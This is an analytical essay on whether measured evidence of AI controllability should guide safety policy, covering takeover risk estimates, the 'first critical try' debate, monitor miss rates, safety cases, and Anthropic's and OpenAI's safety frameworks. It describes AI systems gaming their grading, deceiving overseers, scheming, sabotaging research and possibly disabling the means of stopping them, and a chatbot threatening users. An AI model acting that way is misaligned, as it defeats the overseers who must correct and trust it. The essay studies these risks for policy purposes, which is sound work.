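In another respect the analogy is too reassuring, because the executive could understand any one of the company's decisions given enough time. Aguirre also argues that superintelligence would think with more complexity and depth than people can, and pausing it would not help with that. Aguirre's five requirements for meaningful control are comprehensibility and the ability to change the system's goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. A pause button provides emergency shutdown but does little for comprehensibility. Aguirre accepts that formally verified systems, extended slowly and with extreme care, might in theory offer a route to controlled superintelligence, but says this would take a near-complete reversal of current priorities.

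### What experts expect

In Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By a takeover, he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He puts the risk over the next year at about 10 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). A constant annual risk of 10 per cent would give a 27 per cent risk over three years and a control half-life of about six and a half years. But the risk may not stay constant, because Christiano expects AI itself to speed up progress (Nichols, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow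 anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*).

Christiano argues that training rewards AI systems for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. The incidents of 2026 offer some support for this, but his 10 per cent estimate is a judgement, not a calculation. It also cannot be compared with the 65 per cent of EleutherAI's runs that ended badly, because a bad ending there meant an uncooperative share above 10 per cent, which is far short of a takeover.

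Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosted the lectures, said that superintelligence is closer than he had believed and that nobody knows how to ensure it stays under control. Field reports that Hinton compared human oversight to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult, and said that nature has few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. This is a reason for caution, but it is limited evidence, because in nature the weaker side did not design the stronger one and could not inspect it or test copies of it.

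In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely and that the right choices would make the risks "very small", but also that development has to slow down. As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei has an obvious commercial interest in the belief that AI can be built safely, though less of one in the belief that development must slow down. Christiano could agree with both and still put the risk at 10 per cent, if developers seem unlikely to make the right choices. They differ more clearly over what to do now. Constantin quotes Christiano as saying that AI companies should stop their work on algorithms "right now", while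 Amodei considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

Other experts doubt that people will lose control at all. Engels and colleagues cited one of them, Yann LeCun, another neural network pioneer. In 2025 the newsletter Understanding AI published a post that was sceptical about how hard it would be to keep AI agents under control. A critic in the comments agreed that much depends on how powerful intelligence is by itself, and on whether people could verify what a superintelligence was doing. A sceptic can point out that even a brilliant system needs money, hardware and permission to act, and has to wait for experiments to finish. Li and colleagues provide some support for this. In their equations, any fixed delay between making an improvement and using it prevents infinite growth in a finite time, although growth remains extremely fast.

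The critic replied that AI could be dangerous without being vastly more intelligent than people. Suppose AI systems are only slightly better than the best human experts, but work 100 times as fast and cost one cent an hour instead of $100. If they did trillions of years' worth of expert work every year, controlling them would probably be expensive and might be impossible. This is a strong reply to anyone who pictures confining a single agent, because the permissions and checks that contain one agent would have to work across an economy that depended on such agents. It is much weaker against a sceptic who doubts that companies will ever run AI on that scale without first building adequate oversight.

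## Whether measured evidence should replace theoretical assurances

The argument for basing safety policy on measured limits has four premises:

1. Nobody can now give a theoretical assurance that covers the AI systems in use.
2. People's control of AI weakens measurably as the capability gap grows.
3. Weakening at small gaps tells people something about larger ones.
4. Policy that follows measured limits does better than policy that follows promises or fears.

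Few people dispute that theoretical assurances are missing. The disagreement is mostly about whether results from small capability gaps are a guide to large ones, and what governments should do while the evidence is poor.

### Assurances for today's systems

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, some nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report states that computer scientists cannot yet give "robust, quantifiable assurances" that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours, whereas systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability targets. Proofs can cover some of the software around an AI system, and guaranteed safe AI may one day cover more, but neither covers the behaviour of the models companies sell now.

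Measurements can be poor even when there is no theoretical assurance to rely on instead. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that developers had adjusted to sound warm. These models' rates of errors, such as unsafe medical advice, were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. A regulator who relied on the scores would have missed the difference in reliability.

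### Whether control weakens with the gap

On some tasks, oversight clearly gets worse as the capability gap between the AI and its overseer widens. This happened in Engels and colleagues' game of hidden code faults and in Burns and colleagues' chess experiments. But a more capable AI can also make oversight easier, as more persuasive debaters did for the judges in Khan and colleagues' study.

These experiments also measured only oversight. Nobody has measured how people's ability to stop or correct an AI system changes with the capability gap, so the premise is too strong. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that on some tasks a given overseer catches less as the AI gets better. That is enough for a regulator who decides about one use of AI at a time, but not for setting a single level of capability above which control fails.

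### A failure that comes only once

Researchers at MIRI think evidence from small capability gaps will be unreliable when people most need it. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky gives one reason in *AGI Ruin* (2022): "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". His *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) explains the point with three historical failures.

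The first is Viking 1, which had been working on Mars for six years when engineers sent it new software in November 1982 to protect its battery. Until then, the engineers had been able to correct errors from Earth, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive another update to undo the mistake.

NASA lost the Mars Observer probe after 11 months in space, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The likely cause was fuel and oxidiser that had leaked past a valve and built up in the pipes. NASA understood the physics and had flown earlier probes, but ground tests could not fully reproduce those 11 months in zero gravity.

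In 1940, French commanders expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would have given them time to move troops there. The Germans came through too quickly for that, and France did not get a second chance to stop them.

Yudkowsky argues that AI researchers can experiment only on systems that will not kill everyone if the experiment goes wrong, but need conclusions that hold for systems that could. He argues that an AI that reasons well will know which of these situations it is in. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion, even if they have grown no cleverer in between. Measured bounds may therefore miss an AI's worst behaviour, because no test can bring out behaviour that appears only when the AI can win.

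Yudkowsky's question is whether people learn enough from weaker systems, though critics have often misread him as claiming that they learn nothing. A commenter on *Irretrievability* compares these critics to someone who, when asked whether a painter will sell enough pictures to cover the rent, replies that selling pictures brings in money.

### How much carries over

Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, accepts that there may be a first occasion on which AI systems could take over, but denies that this alone is alarming. Someone who drinks a bottle of water containing a deadly poison will not learn from the mistake, but people drink bottled water because it is almost certainly not poisoned. People also landed on the moon at the first attempt, after practising in safer settings that were similar enough. The danger depends on whether AI offers such settings, and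 Carlsmith thinks it may not, particularly if AI systems work against attempts to learn their motives.

Carlsmith also suggests trying to prevent AI systems from getting the chance to take over. Governments and companies could try to keep the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI system could take over alone. It would be harder to prevent a group of systems from becoming able to do so together, because people would probably rely on some powerful AI systems to restrain others.

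Early warnings are another source of hope. Sam Marks, quoted by a commenter on *Irretrievability*, expects that AI systems may try to deceive people before they can do it competently. The intrusions of 2026 give this some support, since Anthropic found them, although one went unnoticed for months. A passage in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* allows that an AI that expects stronger rivals later might attempt a takeover with only a 10 per cent chance of success. But the passage adds that a system with a 95 per cent chance would still be in a significantly new situation, which the earlier failure might not have prepared anyone for.

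Time to learn could matter as much as warnings. In the discussion of *The Problem* on LessWrong, one critic estimates, by judgement rather than calculation, that three years of working with AI systems close to human ability, before any were obviously superintelligent, would make a takeover look about a third as likely. Nobody in these debates has an estimate of how much of what people learned from those systems would apply to superintelligent ones, and the historical cases don't provide one. The moon landing and the defence of France both had to work the first time. The moon landing succeeded and the defence of France failed, though another commenter points out that Germany also had only one attempt.

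A regulator can treat measured failure at a small capability gap as a reason for caution, even if nobody can forecast the failure rate at a larger one. Yudkowsky's argument mainly undermines good results, because a system that behaves well when it is weak may not do so when it is strong. It undermines bad results much less. If engineers already miss many of the faults introduced by an AI slightly more able than they are, the regulator need only assume that a larger gap will not make their job easier. That assumption could be wrong, since stronger systems might be better aligned or come with better AI overseers, but the regulator can wait for someone to demonstrate the improvement before relaxing the rules.

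### Researchers who misread their results

Even at a small gap, a test may not measure what people think it measures. *The Case Against AI Control Research* (Wentworth, 2025) criticises research on preventing harm from early powerful AI systems that secretly work against their overseers. Wentworth expects most of the danger to come instead from a company asking its AI how to align superintelligence, getting a plausible but wrong answer, and acting on it because nobody can tell that it is wrong. In one version of this scenario, a researcher invents a test of whether the AI is really solving hard problems, but the test measures something else. Wentworth considers this the normal result of experimenting in a field that people do not yet understand deeply.

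A safety test can measure the wrong thing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a study of benchmarks meant to measure how harmless AI systems are. Many of them mostly reflected general ability, so a developer could have trained a more capable model and reported it as a safer one. Running more trials does not fix this problem. If there is a one in five chance that a test measures the wrong thing, ten times as many trials without a failure would make the upper bound on the measured failure rate ten times tighter, but the chance that the test measures the wrong thing would still be one in five.

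Wentworth also doubts that results will survive even fairly minor changes in how AI systems work. If a future system's written reasoning were as long as the records of a whole simulated society, nobody could read it all, and some part would probably discuss deception even if the system as a whole were well aligned. The text might also reveal little about what the system does, just as a charity's internal discussions of poverty may reveal little about its effects on poverty. A failure rate that researchers measured by reading a page or two of reasoning would not apply to such a system.

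Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a leading supporter of the work Wentworth criticises, replied that these were reasonable points about its limits. But he thinks preventing early AI systems from escaping or sabotaging research is valuable whatever comes later, and that the techniques would probably also help with "moderately superintelligent" systems. About eight months later, Wentworth answered that they had identified their disagreement, over how likely such scheming is and how hard it is to fix, but had not argued it out.

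That exchange barely addressed the problem of misread results. The best reply is that researchers can catch many misreadings by measuring again in a different way, as Baig and colleagues did when they swapped the order of research proposals. This works when there is an outcome or a second measurement to compare with, but it helps much less with a plan for aligning superintelligence, which nobody can test safely.

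### Waiting for evidence

Good evidence can still come too late. Casper and colleagues value evidence, but argue that governments neglect some risks if they demand too much of it before they regulate. Companies choose what evidence to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and there is no record of a kind of disaster that has never happened. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, which was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. That record was weak evidence of safety, because nine successes leave about a 9 per cent chance of failure on the next attempt, according to the formula for track records that Littlewood and Strigini used.

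Industries have also used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped the company do this, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues see a similar pattern in the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Members of Congress who opposed the bill wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass-casualty harm from advanced models, and Newsom said that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. The newsletter Transformer noted that many people calling for evidence-based policy at the time doubted that AI could ever be catastrophic. The resemblance to the tobacco industry is a reason to look closely at such calls, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, because people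 also ask for evidence of dangers that turn out not to exist.

Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench rules that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed, because AI changes faster than researchers can study it. Rules based on how much computing power a developer used to train a model show the danger of acting early. They may miss some very capable systems, because developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power when it answers.

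Casper and colleagues reduce the dilemma by separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, as a ban on a food ingredient does, while process regulation limits how they do it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to require developers to register their most advanced systems, pay for outside risk assessments and report incidents, because these rules produce the missing evidence. A poorly chosen threshold also does less damage in process regulation, since a company covered by mistake only has to do some extra paperwork. Casper and colleagues accept that the information might lead to stricter rules later, but say it would do so only if it persuaded policymakers.

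The case for evidence-based policy is more moderate than the positions of some people who invoke it. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, in a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticise, ask for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal policy". Such policy is expensive and hard to reverse, so it does more damage if it is aimed at the wrong risk. Supporters also ask how much danger AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. The answer can help policymakers find a better place to act, such as the sale of biological materials, where controls would hinder an attacker with or without AI.

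Many supporters also want governments to help produce evidence by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more and protecting outside researchers from legal threats. Some favour agreeing in advance how to respond to a particular finding, since people who disagree about when that finding will come may still agree on what to do if it does. They are close to Casper and colleagues on all this, but the two sides still disagree about how to tell when there is enough evidence. Bommasani and co-authors set milestones such as a taxonomy of risks. Casper and colleagues consider these so vague that nobody could tell when they had been met, and a standard like that can postpone a decision indefinitely.

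Policy that follows measured limits therefore does better only if it also says what happens when the measurements are inconclusive.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose an online shop wants to let its AI agent change payment code without an engineer reading each change. An automated monitor would look for serious faults instead, and a regulator allows it to miss at most 0.5 per cent of them. In a test with 500 faulty changes, the monitor misses two, or 0.4 per cent. The lower bound on the true miss rate is about 0.07 per cent and the upper bound about 1.25 per cent, each with 95 per cent confidence. The legal limit lies between these bounds, so the test does not show whether the monitor meets it.

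The lower bound is below 0.5 per cent and the upper bound is above it, so the shop can go ahead if the regulator has to prove that the plan is dangerous, but not if the shop has to prove that it is safe.

The burden of proof also affects which mistakes are common. If the regulator had to prove danger, it would need to see at least six misses in 500 trials. A monitor that missed 1 per cent of faults, twice the limit, would avoid a ban about 62 per cent of the time, and a shop that ran no tests would always avoid one. If the shop had to prove safety, no monitor could pass a 500-trial test, because even with no misses the upper bound would be 0.6 per cent, above the 0.5 per cent limit. A perfect monitor would need about 600 trials to pass, and one that missed 0.4 per cent of faults would need about 14,000. Shops would therefore benefit from testing as little as possible when the regulator bears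 the burden. When they bear it themselves, they would benefit from testing a lot, but also from making the tests easy.

Developers faced a choice like this in 2025, when, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies' tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A company that waited for proof of danger would have released its model as usual, and one that required proof of safety would have held it back. These companies released their models with additional safeguards. That was a reasonable compromise, but it leaves the question of whether to require proof that the safeguards work or wait for proof that they don't.

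Who should bear the burden of proof depends on how much harm each mistake would do and whether it can be undone. If a bad change to the checkout costs the shop a day's sales and an engineer can restore the old version, the regulator can let the shop try. If an agent can alter the training of its successors, wrongly permitting it may do permanent damage, while the regulator can reverse a wrong refusal when better evidence arrives. Refusal can also do harm by delaying useful research or giving an advantage to a less careful competitor. But the possibility of a single, irreversible failure is a good reason to put the burden on the developer, even if nobody knows how well results from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones.

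The burden of proof should shift when there is some reason to think that failure is reasonably likely. Measured failures of oversight at small capability gaps are such a reason. Proof should not be required for everything, because then nobody could drink from the bottle of water in Carlsmith's example.

### Using theory to choose measurements

People can take a middle position between trusting measurements and trusting theory. They can use theory to decide what to measure and to work out when a measurement will carry over to a new system, without treating the theory itself as the assurance. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, want measurements of AI risk to become precise and repeatable, partly so that developers need smaller safety margins. They separately define validity as how well a measurement captures what it claims to measure. Repeating a test can show that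 it is precise, but judging its validity takes some idea of how control fails.

A commenter on *Irretrievability* describes Yudkowsky's three examples as races between how fast something goes off course and how fast people can correct it. Viking 1's controllers lost their only means of correction. Mars Observer's controllers could not see the problem growing. French commanders overestimated how long the Germans would take and how quickly they themselves could respond. This comparison suggests what to measure in an AI agent. Testers could measure how much damage it can do in an hour, how long people take to notice and stop it, and whether it can disable the means of stopping it. A test that only counts how many faults a monitor catches measures none of these.

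The shop could then state the conditions under which its 0.4 per cent miss rate is valid. The figure applies only while the agent cannot alter the monitor, behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and makes faults that resemble those in the test and are no better hidden. The regulator could make the shop check these conditions regularly and repeat the measurement whenever one of them fails. Outsiders could then challenge the assumptions, as they can with guaranteed safe AI.

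The list of conditions may still omit the one that matters, as NASA's tests omitted 11 months in zero gravity. Yudkowsky thinks careful engineers succeed mainly because they start from designs that well-understood science says should work, and that AI developers have nothing comparable. Good aerospace engineers would refuse to build a contagious virus that reverses ageing, because careful testing cannot make up for a missing theory. The middle position similarly implies that a developer who cannot say why a measurement should hold for a more capable system cannot use that measurement to justify building the system. Yudkowsky thinks this requirement already rules out superintelligence built with anything like modern methods, while Carlsmith leaves open whether researchers can learn enough from safer systems first.

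## How safety cases, company frameworks and laws use evidence of control

A developer that relies on a measurement to justify a more capable system has to explain why the measurement should still hold for that system, and can do so in a safety case. Some companies have promised to make such arguments once their models reach certain levels of ability, and several governments now require companies to publish such promises. Companies can therefore rarely base a decision on an experiment's failure rate alone, because someone at the company first has to judge what the rate implies.

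### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. Suppose the online shop claims that its AI agent will cause fewer than one serious payment failure in ten years. Its evidence is a test in which a monitor caught 190 of 200 planted faults. The shop still has to argue that the agent's own faults will resemble the planted ones, that it knows roughly how many faults the agent produces, and that an engineer will act on each alert before customers lose money. Once this argument is written down, a critic can challenge the assumption about engineers without disputing the test.

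*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main arguments an AI developer can make that its system is safe. The simplest is that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if nobody tried to stop it. If it could, the developer can argue that monitoring, restricted access and other safeguards would contain it. If those safeguards might fail, the developer has to argue that people can trust the system not to do harm. The paper adds that, for very advanced systems, the developer could defer to AI advisers that have proved credible.

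Inability is the most convenient argument because it doesn't depend on the system's goals. It gets weaker as systems become more capable, and in practice it fails even sooner, because models pass the available tests before anyone knows whether they are dangerous. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models passed most of the tests for biological weapons risk that it could run quickly. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

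A developer in this position has to rely on containment, which is harder to support because it requires an upper bound on how often safeguards fail against an AI that is trying to defeat them. If the developer can't get that bound, it has to rely on trust, which is harder still to support because much of the evidence comes from tests that the model may recognise as tests.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) anticipates this progression. It expects that a case against sabotage by AI systems may at first rest largely on the limits of what they can do, and will later need some combination of restricted access, monitoring and evidence about how the models tend to behave. The company's August 2026 risk report already combined all of these. Its section on misalignment makes eight numbered claims, including that the company has considered enough of the ways things could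 go wrong. Every safety case depends on a claim like that, and no test can establish it. The section also includes Claude's review of the assessment, a small step towards deferring to AI advisers.

### How one weak number decides the result

Suppose a company estimates that its agents make 10 harmful attempts a year, that its monitors miss 5 per cent of them, and that 2 per cent of the missed attempts do severe damage. The expected number of severe events per year is

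10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.01

or one in a century. If the monitors actually miss 50 per cent, it is 0.1, or one in a decade.

The company must then ask whether its figure of 5 per cent could be that wrong. If the figure comes from 10 misses in 200 staged attempts, chance error is a minor concern. The upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is about 8.4 per cent, which would raise the result only to about 0.017. But real attempts may be much harder to spot than staged ones, and the company cannot tell from the 200 results how much harder. Knowing the exact number of real attempts would not help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the least well measured number, which here is the miss rate for real attempts.

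An error in the miss rate can also distort the estimated number of attempts. The company cannot count attempts that its monitors miss, so it has to infer the total from those they catch. If they catch 9.5 a year on average, and the company believes this is 95 per cent of all attempts, it will conclude that there were 10. If the monitors really catch half, there were 19 attempts, of which 9.5 got through, and the expected number of severe events is 0.19. This is 19 times the original estimate, whereas correcting the miss rate but still assuming 10 attempts would give only 10 times.

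A good safety case would say how wrong the weakest number can be before the conclusion changes. Suppose this company will accept at most 0.05 severe events a year. With 9.5 attempts caught and a miss rate of m, the expected number is

9.5 × m / (1 − m) × 0.02

which reaches 0.05 when m is about 21 per cent. The company does not need to prove that its monitors miss only 5 per cent. It needs good evidence that they miss less than 21 per cent of real attempts, and it should spend its testing budget on making the staged attempts harder to catch.

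### Anthropic's fixed thresholds

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first company to publish such a framework, and 11 others have since followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund of the research group GovAI. The policy consisted of "if-then" commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable.

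Anthropic found it harder to keep its measurements fixed than its commitments. Its first policy called for testing every three months and for a buffer, equivalent to a sixfold increase in computing power, between the models it tested and the next threshold. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months and dropped the sixfold figure, because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. It also replaced tests specified in advance with a general duty to show that its models were far enough from each threshold. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy page that, under the first version, it finished one round of tests three days late and, in other rounds, omitted some standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

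In May 2025 the company activated the third of its safety levels, which relied heavily on programs called classifiers to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them when it understood more capable models better.

### Why the company changed the policy

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the plan to define those higher levels. One of Anthropic's three reasons was that thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected, as with biology. It had applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to act. Another reason was that governments had moved slowly on safety and had come to put competitiveness first.

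The third reason was that a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. The research organisation RAND has defined a security standard that would protect a model's weights from theft by the most capable state hackers, and considers it "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to reach, but thought this would defeat their purpose. It also argued that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and the world could be less safe.

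The new policy has one list of measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do, and a more demanding list that it recommends for the whole industry. At most thresholds, the industry list calls for a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic makes very few unconditional promises to meet that standard. It will delay development to produce such an argument if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument, Anthropic will delay as needed to match their precautions.

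The old promise was also weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in earlier versions let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. This is a serious defect in any rule based on measurement if the party being measured also interprets the results.

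### What a risk report must contain

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months in place of the fixed levels. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026 and was still current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026), sets out what each report must contain. For each threat, the report must explain how the harm could come about, what tests show about the models' abilities and behaviour, which safeguards are in place and how well they work, and how much risk remains. It must also state whether the benefits justify that risk. It covers the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, including every model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

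A report must also describe noteworthy cases in which the company's practice differed from what its previous report had promised, and the August report contained a large one. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), the classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate the models' answers. This gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. The setting that switched off blocking also switched off logging, so nobody could have found the gap by checking the records of flagged requests. In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic named these safeguards as one of the policy's successes. Any safety case that assumed they covered all use would have been wrong throughout those 11 months, even if the classifiers had performed well in tests.

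Anthropic's own experts draft each report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models would pose the risk anyway.

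Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that has passed the automated research threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The trust can also ask for a review at any time, and it approves the reviewers. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on companies like it for their income. They see a nearly unredacted report and are asked to publish their comments within 30 days, but their verdict does not bind the company.

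The five changes in version 3.4 show how much the details matter. For example, all staff with ordinary clearance used to get the complete report. Now they get a slightly redacted version, and Anthropic gives the complete one to at least 200 employees. This protects secrets, but it also means fewer people could notice if the public version left out something important.

### What the critics say

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, mainly because a company that has dropped its commitment to pause is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favourably, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think being honest about constraints is better than keeping a promise the company would break. They also value the information about internal models, which no other leading company published in a structured way. They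 still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives an example of this self-assessment. The company had aimed to find ways past its biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounties, which pay people to find such weaknesses. In October 2026 it declared the goal met, nearly three months early. The goal was a good one because it set a comparison in which Anthropic could have done worse than the outsiders. But Anthropic ran both sides of the comparison and judged the result itself.

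Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is much more critical. He objects that the policy sets no conditions Anthropic must meet before releasing a model, and that a company can always produce a safety argument that convinces itself if the release matters enough to it. He also points out that the commitments about competitors omit what he considers the most likely situation, where Anthropic has a strong competitor with weaker safeguards. His most fundamental objection is that the measures planned for automated research address theft, misuse and existing bad behaviour, but not the danger that AI systems will rapidly improve themselves beyond human control.

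Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected some readers to be upset. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his personal post about it, says that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself. The critics have the stronger argument here. If thresholds are valuable because they stop a company from changing its mind under commercial pressure, they have little value in a policy that the company can revise at any time. But Mowshowitz admits that the obvious alternative, having a government judge the arguments, would give officials an arbitrary veto that they could use as leverage.

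### What METR caught in the February report

The policy did not require outside review of the first risk report, but Anthropic arranged some as a pilot. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had passed most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous research ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

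METR found that the lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50% chance", so 16 people who thought the chance was 1 per cent would have produced the same result as 16 who thought it was 45 per cent. Employees also learned from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had crossed a threshold, and the key question was in a table of questions about abilities "we don't expect to see".

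Five of the 16 participants initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Following up only with people who gave worrying answers can only reduce the number of such answers, although METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five. METR also learned that one of them had never directly answered the question; Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no".

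The reviewers also found a gap in the reasoning. Anthropic had concluded that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. But AI systems could still speed up progress dramatically if they ran every experiment while people chose the overall direction. Conducting the survey better would not have fixed this, because its questions were about the wrong thing.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It explains that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report (METR, 2026). It relied instead on its own tests and on months of customer use without any credible report of the model automating an important field of research. That is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but it became available only because Anthropic had already released the model. A company could not use such evidence to decide whether to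 release a model that might do permanent harm.

The review took about two months, from early March to early May. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer. METR could find these problems because it saw the survey questions and could ask what had happened afterwards. A reader of the public report could have learned about the five employees from the model's system card, but could not have known about the missing answer.

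### A threshold that may already have been crossed

Anthropic has defined the threshold for automated AI research in several ways. Until 2026, a model crossed the lower of two thresholds if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Version 3.0 replaced both with a single threshold, which a model crossed if it could compress two years of progress into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The second condition requires progress to be at least twice as fast as it was, or would be, without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

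Progress is twice as fast when one year brings as much as two years did before. If the developer's effective computing power, counting both hardware and better methods, used to grow ninefold in a year, it would now have to grow 81-fold.

The best measurement, METR's estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic, falls on this line, and its interval extends well above and below it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's evidence as showing that the threshold has been crossed. She quotes Anthropic's statement, in a filing for its planned share sale,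 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

When the interval contains the threshold, the outcome depends on who has to prove what. Under the policy, the threshold is met when Anthropic determines that it is, so until then the company is like a shop that may go ahead unless a regulator proves danger. Much of the evidence is also internal to Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at the company's public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump, but its unreleased models rule this out.

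Crossing the threshold would require outside review of heavily redacted reports and trigger Anthropic's commitments about competitors. The company's planned measures would also become due, such as keeping central records of all critical AI development and having AI search them for signs of misconduct by people or models. Crossing the threshold would not by itself stop Anthropic's work. If the company had a clear lead, it would have to delay until it could make a strong argument for safety. Without a clear lead, the policy would let it decide whether to delay.

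### OpenAI's thresholds and the Astra decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still has fixed thresholds. The April 2025 version tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" ability in one of them needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" ability also needs them during development, and OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. An internal group of safety advisers reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Sandbagging and undermining safeguards, which bear most directly on control, are only research categories and have no thresholds.

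On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had Critical cybersecurity ability under the framework. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (2026), a model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find and exploit severe, previously unknown flaws in real software or carry out complex attacks on highly secure targets. The same article reported that OpenAI paused some internal development. The company also announced stricter security, wider testing and work with government agencies, according to *OpenAI Warns Astra Model May Hit Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

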